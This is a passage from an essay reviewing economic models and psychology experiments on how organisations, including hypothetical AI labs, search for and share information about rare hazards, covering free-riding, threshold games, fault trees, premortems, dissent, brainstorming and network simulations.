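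They propose charging each member for the losses that the others actually suffer, and paying it a fixed sum equal to what those losses would average if everyone searched and shared as they should. In the two-lab example, each lab would pay 10 whenever the other had the accident and would receive 2.5 regardless. A second search would then be worth 5 to the lab that made it, so both would search, and the payments would cancel out on average. But whoever runs the scheme has to know every member's risks and possible losses, which nobody knows for a rare catastrophe. Each charge also falls due only after the loss, when the lab that owes it may no longer exist. *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management* (Alpcan, 2018) bases subsidies on actions a manager can observe, because units may misreport what they need, but those units are divisions of a single organisation rather than competitors.

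### When sharing encourages more investment

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms with competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. When one firm invests or shares more, the other does more of both, provided that neither firm's investment takes too many of the other's customers.

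Customers have more confidence in a firm when they know that it learns from a rival that invests heavily in security, so a firm that shares increases its rival's sales. The rival can then charge more, which allows the first firm to charge more too. Sharing therefore benefits the firm that shares by weakening price competition, which is why, in the model, firms share most in the industries where they compete most closely. But customers face higher prices, and Gal-Or and Ghose warn that firms should not be free to use such an alliance to fix prices.

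Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference from the earlier model mainly to this effect on demand. If the effect were negative, the firms in their model would share nothing. Something like free-riding also returns when each sale adds to security costs. Shared knowledge then lowers the rival's cost per sale, so the rival cuts its prices, and both firms have less reason to share.

The two models also define investment differently. Gordon and colleagues count money spent, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's model investment can mean the level of security a firm reaches, which is cheaper to raise with a rival's knowledge. A firm could therefore spend less and still "invest" more in this second sense. The models differ more on how much effort firms will make than on how secure they will be. That effort matters in itself for finding unknown hazards, because the number of people looking affects what is found.

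For AI labs, the demand effect would require customers to notice that labs exchange reports and to pay more because of it. Business customers might do so if the reports cover ordinary security flaws, but they seem less likely to if the reports cover a kind of catastrophe that nobody has experienced.

Sharing can also encourage effort in a way that does not depend on customers. Gordon and colleagues note that spending would rise if shared information made a firm's own spending more productive. They call this unrealistic, but it may be realistic for imaginative anticipation, where one person's scenario often suggests another. Suppose the two labs tell each other where they plan to look, so that a second search finds 70 per cent of what the first would miss, rather than 50 per cent. The second search is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5 to the lab that makes it, so both labs search and together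 gain 11.

The basic example assumes that both labs decide whether to search before either has a result. If the second lab can wait and learns that the first found nothing, a search is worth 2 to it, so it goes ahead. The joint gain averages 10.5, because the second lab searches only if the first search fails. This works only if labs report searches that found nothing and one of them is willing to go first.

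### Shared harm, trade secrets and contribution rules

The basic example leaves out any effect of one lab's accident on the other. Suppose that each accident also costs the other lab 4, perhaps because customers lose trust in the whole industry. The lab that makes the second search then saves 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, which is more than the search costs, so both labs search. A lab that finds the hazard also has a reason to tell its rival, since the rival's accident would cost it 4.

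Free-riding can persist even when an accident harms both labs. Suppose instead that the first accident at either lab closes both, and each loses 10. Without sharing, a lab's search helps only if the other lab also finds the hazard, so neither searches. With sharing, one search can save both labs, but a second is again worth only 2.5 to the lab that does it. Sharing therefore raises the joint gain from 0 to 7, but only one search takes place, although two would produce a larger joint gain.

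The risk of revealing trade secrets discourages sharing. In the basic example, a lab gains nothing by warning its rival, so even a small cost would stop it from doing so. Forcing labs to report could make things worse by discouraging them from searching. If each report gave away secrets worth 5 to the sender, a lab searching alone would gain 5, spend 3 on the search and lose 2.5 on average through the report, leaving it 0.5 worse off. Nobody would search, and the joint gain would fall from 4 to nothing. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the cost of leaks rises faster the more a firm shares, so firms share some of their information but never all of it. They report that in January 2003 Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems. The company claimed that CERT had passed its reports to third parties, including potential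 competitors.

Labs can discourage free-riding by letting only contributors read the reports, but whether this works depends on what counts as a contribution. If the labs can verify that each has searched, a lab gains 4.5 by searching and nothing otherwise, so both search and the joint gain reaches 9. If a lab has to submit a finding, the rule achieves nothing in this example, because a lab that found the hazard does not need the other's report and a lab that found nothing cannot read it. With many hazards, the labs could trade different findings, but a lab that searched hard and found nothing would still get nothing. If any report counts, a lab can free-ride by submitting something trivial.

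| Version of the example | Joint gain without sharing | Joint gain with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 (both search) | 7 (one searches) |
| Each accident also costs the other lab 4 | 8 (both search) | 15 (both search) |
| First accident closes both labs | 0 (neither searches) | 7 (one searches) |
| Compulsory reports that cost the sender 5 | 4 (both search) | 0 (neither searches) |
| Only labs that have searched may read | 4 (both search) | 9 (both search) |

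Excluding labs that do not contribute can also do harm. A small lab for which a search would cost 8 would stay out and then suffer a loss of 10 that a single message could have prevented. If its accident would close every lab, the others would have to warn it anyway, and it would know that. Contribution rules are therefore hardest to enforce when a catastrophe would harm everyone.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

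In the examples so far, each search improves the odds by a known amount. With some dangers, however, precautions may do little unless their total passes a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this with 400 students in Germany. The students played in groups of ten and were not told that climate change was the motive.

Each player could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips. Everyone saw these figures, but none was binding.

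When the threshold was known, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, one player had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the size of the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. Barrett (2012) had derived the same contrast from theory in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*.

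The arithmetic resembles that of the two labs. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer and €1.50 to the group. The buyer gains only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges, with 100 new students for each.

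| Threshold | Chips needed for certain safety | Average bought | Groups certain to be safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and no group in the third or fourth row had any chance. In theory, players beyond the dividing line would buy nothing, but many bought the ten cheap chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, experiments have given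 conflicting results on whether hiding the odds does further harm.

The participants were students who played one round for small sums, with equal resources and no way to punish each other. Rival labs differ in size and deal with each other repeatedly, so the exact dividing line means little outside the game. The underlying incentive could still apply to labs, which might then take cheap precautions and leave out expensive ones.

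*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the games to AI labs. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain, because each player doubts that the others will act. The 2012 results contradict the claim about consequences. They also show that doubt about others is not the main reason cooperation collapses. With the widest range of possible thresholds, a player who was sure that everyone else would buy 20 chips would still do better by buying only 10.

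This affects which remedy to choose. Mengesha proposes a registry where labs and other organisations file plans for responding to given scenarios. Filed plans would reduce doubt about what others intend, but players in the games could already see each other's pledges, and in the widest range most broke their own. Mengesha also suggests bonds that a lab would forfeit if it failed to act. These are more promising because they add a financial penalty for breaking a promise. In the widest range, a fine of just over €0.80 for each missing chip would make it worthwhile for a player to buy all 20 if the others did.

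The games also suggest that imagining new ways for a model to fail could weaken coordination between labs, because it may show that the danger could begin earlier or later than people thought. When the range of possible danger points widened from 10 chips to 20, the share of groups that bought enough chips to be certain of safety fell from four in ten to none. Hiding the new scenarios would be no better, since the labs would then agree on a total that might be too low. Sharing findings can narrow the range, but perhaps not by enough. Groups facing a range of 30 chips bought 113 on average, compared with 77 for a range of 100, but none of them escaped the danger.

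## Experiments on imagining what could go wrong

Economic models of search usually give each searcher a fixed chance of finding a hazard, such as the 50 per cent in the two-lab example. Psychologists have run experiments on what might change that chance. They test whether people notice that a list of dangers is incomplete, and whether changing the instructions or the mix of people helps them add to it.

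### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that branches from an unwanted event into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice missing branches. The full tree for a car failing to start had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a tree without three of the named branches. Everyone read that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

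*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages for 93 students who saw the full tree and 29 who saw the shortened one. It also gives averages for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience, 13 of whom saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share into "other".

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, shortened tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, shortened tree |
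|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 11% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 25% | removed |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 3% | removed |
| Other | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| "Other" with full allowance for the gap | | 47% | | 44% |

The students' figure for "other" should have risen from 8 to 47 per cent, but it only reached 14. They assigned most of the missing share to the causes still listed. Another 26 students, whose tree left out the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "other" 23 per cent when it should have had 61. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list can therefore distort both the ranking of known hazards and the estimate of total danger.

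Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. To account for the three missing branches, each group should have moved 38 or 39 percentage points into "other". The mechanics moved about 16 and the students 6. With so few mechanics, the difference could be due to chance, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still adjusted too little. Mechanics have seen thousands of cars that would not start, but nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe caused by an AI agent.

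*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that the error came mainly from availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and a printed branch brings examples to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to added to the error. The paper also tested whether readers might be trusting the tree to include the important causes, by varying how credible it seemed, and found that this did not explain the error. A line at the bottom of a hazard list saying "this list may be incomplete" is unlikely to achieve much, since the students had read such a line and still made the error.

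Slovic and colleagues also collected hazards that professional analysts had overlooked. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. In both cases the overlooked hazard was a connection between parts. If each unit in an organisation lists only the hazards in its own part, such connections may be missing from every list, so units need to share information as well as use their imagination to find them.

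### Explaining a failure as if it had already happened

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the future*, asked some people to explain an event as if it were certain and others to explain it as something that might happen. According to Collins's summary in *The premortem*, people gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they treated the event as certain. Certainty mattered more than whether the event lay in the past or the future.

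The popular version of this finding is much stronger. The psychologist Gary Klein, who made the idea famous among managers, wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that it improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins points out that the 1989 study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it does not support the word "correctly". Someone who would have listed ten reasons might now list thirteen, and the extra three could be real dangers or restatements of the first ten.

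Klein's method, the premortem, starts with a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each member works alone to write down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. Klein's main argument for the method is that people with doubts often keep quiet during planning, and the exercise makes it safe for them to speak.

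His examples have more to do with sharing information than with imagination. In a military project, someone who had been silent until then said that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a corporate review came up in the premortem that nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute meeting. In each case somebody already knew the important fact. Experiments in which students assess an unfamiliar plan would miss the benefit of getting people to share what they know, so they may understate how much a premortem helps a real team.

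In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students each use one of five procedures to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

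Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan to have everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. The reported effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure improved idea generation, but the results they report are ratings of confidence and understanding. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. People often are too confident about plans, but nobody carried out the plans in these experiments, so we can't tell whether the participants were.

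*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) came closer to testing foresight. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that would set it off near its target. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams using the premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams using ordinary brainstorming. They also found more of the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based. This is better evidence than a count of reasons because the results could be compared with a real outcome, but it comes from perhaps twenty teams and a single project.

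There is even less evidence that premortems prevent failures. When 52 army cadets planned short field exercises in teams, they committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after the standard military procedure, and planning took no longer. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems carried out over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. These were real projects with serious hazards, but the reviewers were assessing their own practice.

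Most experiments on foresight count reasons, rate ideas or measure confidence. It is hard to see how they could test whether a method prevents rare disasters. Suppose a method halves the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 projects to 1 in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 projects that used the method and another 47,000 that did not.

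Premortems can also create risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used the method in the US government, warn that the results, or even the fact that a premortem took place, may leak and weaken support for a policy. Participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan or drag out the process. Miller and Rosenblum therefore ran premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. As with other confidential advice, this means outsiders can learn less from them.

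### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A premortem gives everyone permission to criticise. An older method is to appoint one person as devil's advocate, who must argue against the majority whatever she thinks. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Participants discussed a compensation case, and each learned on the first ballot that two others shared her preference for a low award. Depending on the group, a third person either agreed as well or argued for a high award, out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had programmed all the arguments in advance and gave the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate identical ones, so any difference in their effects had to come from what participants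 believed about the dissenter's sincerity. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate had thought mainly of further support for their original view.

Participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the weak effect. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared devil's advocates whose real opinion the group knew with others whose opinion it did not. It also assessed the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate.

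Nemeth suggests a reason in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Someone who really disagrees stimulates others' thinking, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to think for themselves.

A devil's advocate may still help when group members already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups of three that divided money between two alternatives over several rounds, a type of task often used to test whether people keep putting money into a losing course. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may have helped members express their existing disagreement. Disagreement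 also helps groups use the facts they have. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found that groups made better decisions when their members began with different preferences, even when nobody had preferred the best option at first.

A lab that wants unfamiliar scenarios would therefore do better to include people who really disagree about its models than to rotate the role of critic among people who agree. This is harder to arrange, because a manager can't assign someone an opinion the way she can assign a role, and a sincere critic has to keep working with the same colleagues afterwards.

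### Working alone and working together

Many organisations look for new ideas by brainstorming, in which members of a group call out as many ideas as they can and nobody may criticise. To test whether working in a group helps, researchers compare the group's ideas with the combined ideas of the same number of people working alone, counting duplicates only once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, confirmed that people working alone usually produce more ideas in total. According to Keysor and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) reached the same conclusion.

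There are three common explanations for why people produce fewer ideas in groups: they make less effort, they fear what others will think of their ideas, or they lose ideas while waiting to speak. Diehl and Stroebe tested each of these and found that waiting accounted for most of the loss. They put participants in separate rooms and let some of them speak only when no one else was speaking. Those participants produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak at any time. Exchanging ideas by computer can reduce this problem. DeRosa, Smith and Hantula (2007) combined the results of many experiments and found that groups working this way produced more ideas than groups meeting face to face.

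Klein's premortem avoids much of the waiting, because members write their lists before anyone speaks. Keysor and colleagues also compared students who did a premortem alone with students whose premortem included a group stage, 43 in total, and found no significant difference in confidence. They took this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. But an experiment that small would reliably detect only a large difference. They also did not compare how many different ideas the students produced, and brainstorming groups fall short on that measure.

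Brainstorming's ban on criticism may also be a mistake. *The liberating role of conflict in group creativity* (2004) compared the usual brainstorming instructions with instructions to debate and criticise, in the United States and France. Groups told to debate generally produced more ideas in both countries. Together with the research on waiting, this suggests that people should write scenarios alone first and argue about them afterwards.

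These results may not carry over fully to organisations with specialised units. Students in a brainstorming experiment all know roughly the same things, so they lose little by working apart. Scenario writers at the imaginary AI lab would lose more, because they need facts from the testers' logs. As with the two reviewers of warnings, the lab could circulate the facts first and have people exchange opinions later.

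People who write alone may lose some of their independence if they all consult the same language model. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, found that people who used the chatbot came up with ideas that were more alike than those of people who did not. The tasks were everyday creative ones, such as inventing a toy. If the same happens with failure scenarios, each writer's scenarios might improve while the combined list covers fewer hazards.

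### How detailed scenarios inflate probabilities

The availability that hides a missing branch can also exaggerate a danger that someone has described in detail. Slovic and colleagues warn that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. They cite scientists in the 1970s who publicly raised the remote risk of newly engineered organisms contaminating the outside world. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people first praised the scientists for acting responsibly, but the debate moved to increasingly frightening scenarios and the public eventually vilified the scientists. Others who saw this would have had a reason to keep their own scenarios private.

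*Biases in Estimating Probabilities* reports that when CIA analysts use techniques designed for unlikely hypotheses, they usually end up taking the "unlikely" scenario a little more seriously. That is partly the purpose of the techniques, but it is a mistake when analysts raise their estimate of the probability only because the scenario has become easier to picture.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found clear signs of such a mistake. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists estimated the chances of various futures for countries such as Canada and worked through detailed scenarios leading to each one. Their probabilities for a complete set of outcomes, only one of which could happen, then added up to more than 1. Experts who drew on many different ideas made this mistake more than those who relied on one big theory, although they were usually the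 better forecasters and a scenario team would probably want to recruit them.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains how this happens. People do not judge an event directly. They judge a description of it by the amount of evidence, or support, that the description brings to mind:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

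A detailed description usually brings more support to mind than a general one that covers the same events. Suppose a model's release can be on time, late or cancelled, and each outcome has a support of 4 when someone names it. People asked whether the release will be on time "or not" should give "or not" a support of 8, for late and cancelled together. But "or not" is vague, so suppose it brings only 5 to mind. They then judge the chance of an on-time release to be 4 ÷ 9, or 44 per cent. If they judge each of the other outcomes in the same way, the three probabilities add up to 133 per cent. With the full support of 8, each would have been 33 per cent and the total 100.

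The fault-tree results follow the same pattern. "Other" is a vague description, so people gave it too little weight when it covered three missing branches. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. A higher estimate after a scenario exercise may therefore be a correction, if people had previously given too little thought to what wasn't listed. For a rare catastrophe, there may be no later results to show which estimate was better.

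Experts also tend to be too sure of such numbers. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, all seven ranges would have missed less than 1 per cent of the time.

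A release board can limit the harm from inflated estimates by asking for probabilities that add up to 100 per cent and include "no failure" and "something not listed". It can also ask people who did not write a scenario to estimate its chances. But inflated estimates do less harm if the scenario is used mainly to suggest a test. A count of 3 attempts in 4,000 runs is a better guide to how often an agent tries a stray key than how plausible the scenario sounds.

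## Simulations and experiments on sharing within groups

People who work apart usually produce more ideas in total, but they miss facts their colleagues could have told them. Researchers have used computer simulations and laboratory experiments with groups to study how much contact people should have, and whether sharing facts has different effects from sharing conclusions.

### How copying can end a search too early

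Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated a group whose members all work on the same hard problem. Each simulated member, or agent, has one complete solution with a score. In each round, an agent compares its solution with those of the agents it is connected to and copies the best of theirs if it scores higher than its own. Otherwise, it makes one small random change and keeps it only if the score goes up.

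The problem is rugged, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the others. A solution can therefore be better than every solution one change away and still be far from the best. Suppose a program that monitors an AI model has three settings, each on or off. It scores 10 with all three on, 6 with two on, 4 with one on and 7 with all of them off. An agent with two settings on has a 1 in 3 chance in each round of trying the change that leads to 10. It rejects the other two changes because they lead to 4. But if it is connected to an agent with everything off, it copies that solution at once and scores 7. It is then stuck, because any single change would lower its score to 4.

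Five rounds without contact would have given the agent an 87 per cent chance of reaching 10. Contact would be useful after that, because an agent that started with everything off can get from 7 to 10 only by copying another agent that has found the better solution.

Lazer and Friedman found the same pattern in whole networks. On complex problems, agents in networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first, but those in slower networks ended up with better solutions. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best. The right amount of contact therefore depends partly on the deadline. A lab that has to choose a safeguard by Friday may do well to copy the best one it has, while a lab with a year to prepare has time to let people try different approaches.

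These agents can see every solution's score, whereas nobody can score a scenario about a disaster that has never happened. People who imagine rare failures would have to copy whichever idea seemed most convincing, which could make early copying more harmful than it is in the simulation.

### Partly isolated teams

*Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006, a working paper published under another title in 2010) simulates an organisation divided into teams. Each agent starts with 100 random beliefs about the world, grouped in blocks of five. An agent earns 5 points for a block if all five beliefs are correct and nothing otherwise, so the highest possible score is 100.

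In each period, an agent finds out which of its contacts score higher than it does. For each of the 100 questions, it adopts the belief held by most of these contacts with a probability of 30 per cent. It cannot tell which beliefs earned them points, so it also copies their mistakes.

The agents started in teams of seven with almost no outside contact. Fang and colleagues then replaced some ties within teams with random ties between teams. Final scores were highest when about 10 per cent were replaced, or roughly two of the 21 ties in a team, and were also high across a broad range around this value. With more outside ties, agents learned faster but became alike sooner and ended with lower scores. When every agent was connected to every other, the average final score was only about 37.

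Complete isolation was worse still, with scores close to zero. This is because each belief in the model has a 1 in 3 chance of being correct at the start, so a whole block has only a 1 in 243 chance. In about 56 per cent of isolated teams of seven, nobody starts with a correct block. Everyone in such a team scores zero, so no one has a better colleague to learn from and the team never improves.

The model supports having a scenario team that mostly works apart but keeps a few contacts elsewhere. However, its agents never think of anything new, so copying can only recombine or reduce the variety present at the start. Real scenario writers could still invent things in isolation, so isolation should harm them less than it harms the simulated agents.

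### An experiment that separated facts from theories

In these simulations, agents exchange complete solutions or beliefs. People also exchange raw facts, and Shore, Bernstein and Lazer designed an experiment to measure the two kinds of exchange separately (*Facts and Figuring*, 2015). In it, 417 people recruited through an American university played 1,120 person-rounds, each of which is one person playing once. The published results use the 816 comparable person-rounds, played by 352 people in 51 groups of 16.

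Each group had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out an imaginary terrorist attack, what the target would be, and where and when it would happen. Participants sat in separate booths and used a computer program adapted from one the US Department of Defense had developed. Everyone started with two clues and could search for more once a minute by typing a keyword. Each problem had 69 to 83 clues, some useless or misleading, and answering one of the four questions took about five clues on average.

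Participants could forward clues to their contacts, with an optional comment. They could also enter their own answers, which Shore and colleagues call theories, and look at their contacts' answers. Nobody learned during the game whether an answer was right. Participants earned 15 cents for each minute that a correct answer stayed entered, up to 60 cents a minute for all four.

The groups differed in who could communicate with whom. The "caveman" network had four tight clusters of four people, with a few links between the clusters. The "hierarchy" had four similar clusters arranged under a centre. In the "rewired caveman", some links within clusters became shortcuts across the network. In the "ring", each person could communicate only with the two people next to them.

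These networks differ in clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. A value of 1 means that all of them are, and 0 means that none are. The table gives estimates for a group playing its first round on the first of three sets of clues.

| | Caveman | Hierarchy | Rewired caveman | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of contacts | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2 |
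| Clustering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Facts found by searching, counting repeats | 267 | 269 | 274 | 313 |
| Times the group found each fact | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Different theories entered | 35 | 36 | 41 | 41 |
| Pay per person per minute | 24.5 cents | 22.9 cents | 22.2 cents | 20.4 cents |

People in the caveman network repeated each other's searches less, because they could see what their contacts had already found. They also entered fewer different theories, but they earned the most. The best test of clustering is the comparison between the caveman and the rewired caveman, since people had almost the same number of contacts in both. In the rewired caveman, which is less clustered, groups repeated searches about 5 per cent more, entered 18 per cent more theories and earned 9 per cent less. These differences are statistically significant, though the difference in pay is only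 just so. The hierarchy did not differ significantly from the caveman on any of the four results, or from the rewired caveman in pay.

Groups in every network found about 65 to 67 different facts, calculated by dividing the number of facts found by the number of times the group found each one. Clustering therefore saved people from repeating work but did not lead them to facts that other groups missed, possibly because there were so few facts to find. In a lab with millions of lines of test logs, people who avoided repetition could use the time to look somewhere new.

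Two things could explain why clustered groups entered fewer theories. Shore and colleagues argue that people who can see each other's theories settle on the same one. But the caveman groups also held correct answers for longer, and someone who has the right answer has less reason to try others. Individual behaviour fits the first explanation better. People in more clustered positions copied their contacts' theories more, and when they copied, they were more likely to copy a wrong one. However, these are correlations, and the total amount of copying did not differ significantly between the four networks.

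Practice affected earnings more than the choice of network did. Groups playing their third round earned about 11 cents more per person per minute than groups playing their first, while the gap between the caveman and ring networks was about 4 cents.

The experiment varied only who could communicate with whom. Shore and colleagues paid everyone for their own correct answers and left out competition and group bonuses to separate the effects of the network from those of rewards. Participants lost nothing by forwarding a clue, and when they shared one, they sent it to all their contacts 93 per cent of the time. A tester whose bonus depends on beating a colleague might behave very differently in the same network.

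### Why different networks win

Shore and colleagues' clustered groups did best, while slow, loosely connected networks did better in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. A large experiment by Mason and Watts (2012) seems to contradict the simulation more directly. People searched for the best place on a hidden map of payoffs, and those in efficient networks, where information reaches everyone in few steps, did better than those in inefficient ones.

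Shore and colleagues think clustering can reconcile the simulation with the map experiment. In the simulation's most efficient network, everyone knows everyone, so the whole network is a single large cluster. In the map experiment, the inefficient networks contained tight local clusters. The results on efficiency differ, but in both studies more clustering went with less exploration. A likely reason is that people are more willing to adopt an idea when several of their contacts already hold it, which happens more easily when those contacts all know each other.

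People can also choose when to copy, while agents in the simulation have to copy any contact who scores higher. A person who sees three colleagues digging in the same place may dig somewhere else. So whether the slower network does better may depend on how people respond to what they see as well as on how quickly they see it.

The task matters just as much. Some experiments only require people to coordinate their choices. In one, each person chooses a colour that has to match, or differ from, their neighbours' colours. Nobody needs to interpret anything, so the task takes hardly any imagination. Groups generally do better with more connections because people know what others are doing. In the attack experiment, people had to interpret clues as well as pool them, and the benefit of pooling them efficiently outweighed the loss of different theories. Shore and colleagues say that the variety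 of theories did not drive performance in their task but could be crucial in others.

How people can send messages also affects the result. In experiments around 1950, where participants could write to only one person at a time, groups of five solved problems better when everyone communicated through one central person than when everyone could communicate with everyone. Shore and colleagues argue that this rule removes much of the benefit of clusters, because a message no longer tells several people the same thing at once. A lab whose staff share a channel is more like the later experiments, while a lab that passes sensitive findings from one named person to another is more like the early ones.

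Having members with different theories probably matters more for imagining an unprecedented failure than it did for the attack task. The clues in that task contained every answer, so a group that collected enough of them could work it out, but no set of test logs fully describes a failure that has not yet happened. Pay in the experiment also depended on how many of the 16 members held the right answer, whereas a lab might need only one person to think of the right danger, as long as the others then took it seriously.

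### Sharing facts without sharing conclusions

Shore and colleagues suggest that people work in clusters and share their raw information widely, but keep the theories that guided their search to themselves. When they need a variety of interpretations later, they should have less contact. An organisation could also use one network for facts and another for interpretations. For example, the imaginary AI lab's reviewers could read the same files but reach their verdicts separately.

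People find it difficult to keep facts and interpretations separate. In the experiment, they added comments to 63 per cent of the clues they shared, and a comment can easily carry an interpretation. Shore and colleagues also point out that people use their theories to decide where to look for facts. Engineers looking for a better protective coating for an electronic device, for example, will not study the sugar content of fruit, however well they divide up the search. The lab's testers logged the expired key because someone had once thought keys might matter. If all the testers share one theory of what can go wrong, their shared logs will have the same gaps, and a writer working alone cannot fill those gaps just by reading.

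Sharing only facts also has drawbacks. A scenario writer may need a tester to tell her that an odd entry came from a broken clock. If a rule stopped the tester from sharing that conclusion, she would waste a week of work. The rule makes most sense for a limited period, such as the days before writers hand in their first drafts.

### Intermittent contact

*How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested whether alternating between isolation and contact could give people the benefits of both. Over several rounds, people in groups of three each tried to find the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). Some never saw the other members' routes, some saw them after every round, and some saw them only after every third round.

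Groups whose members had no contact found the best routes more often than groups in constant contact, but their average route was worse because weaker members had no one to learn from. Groups with intermittent contact found the best routes about as often as those with none, and their average route was about as good as that of the groups in constant contact.

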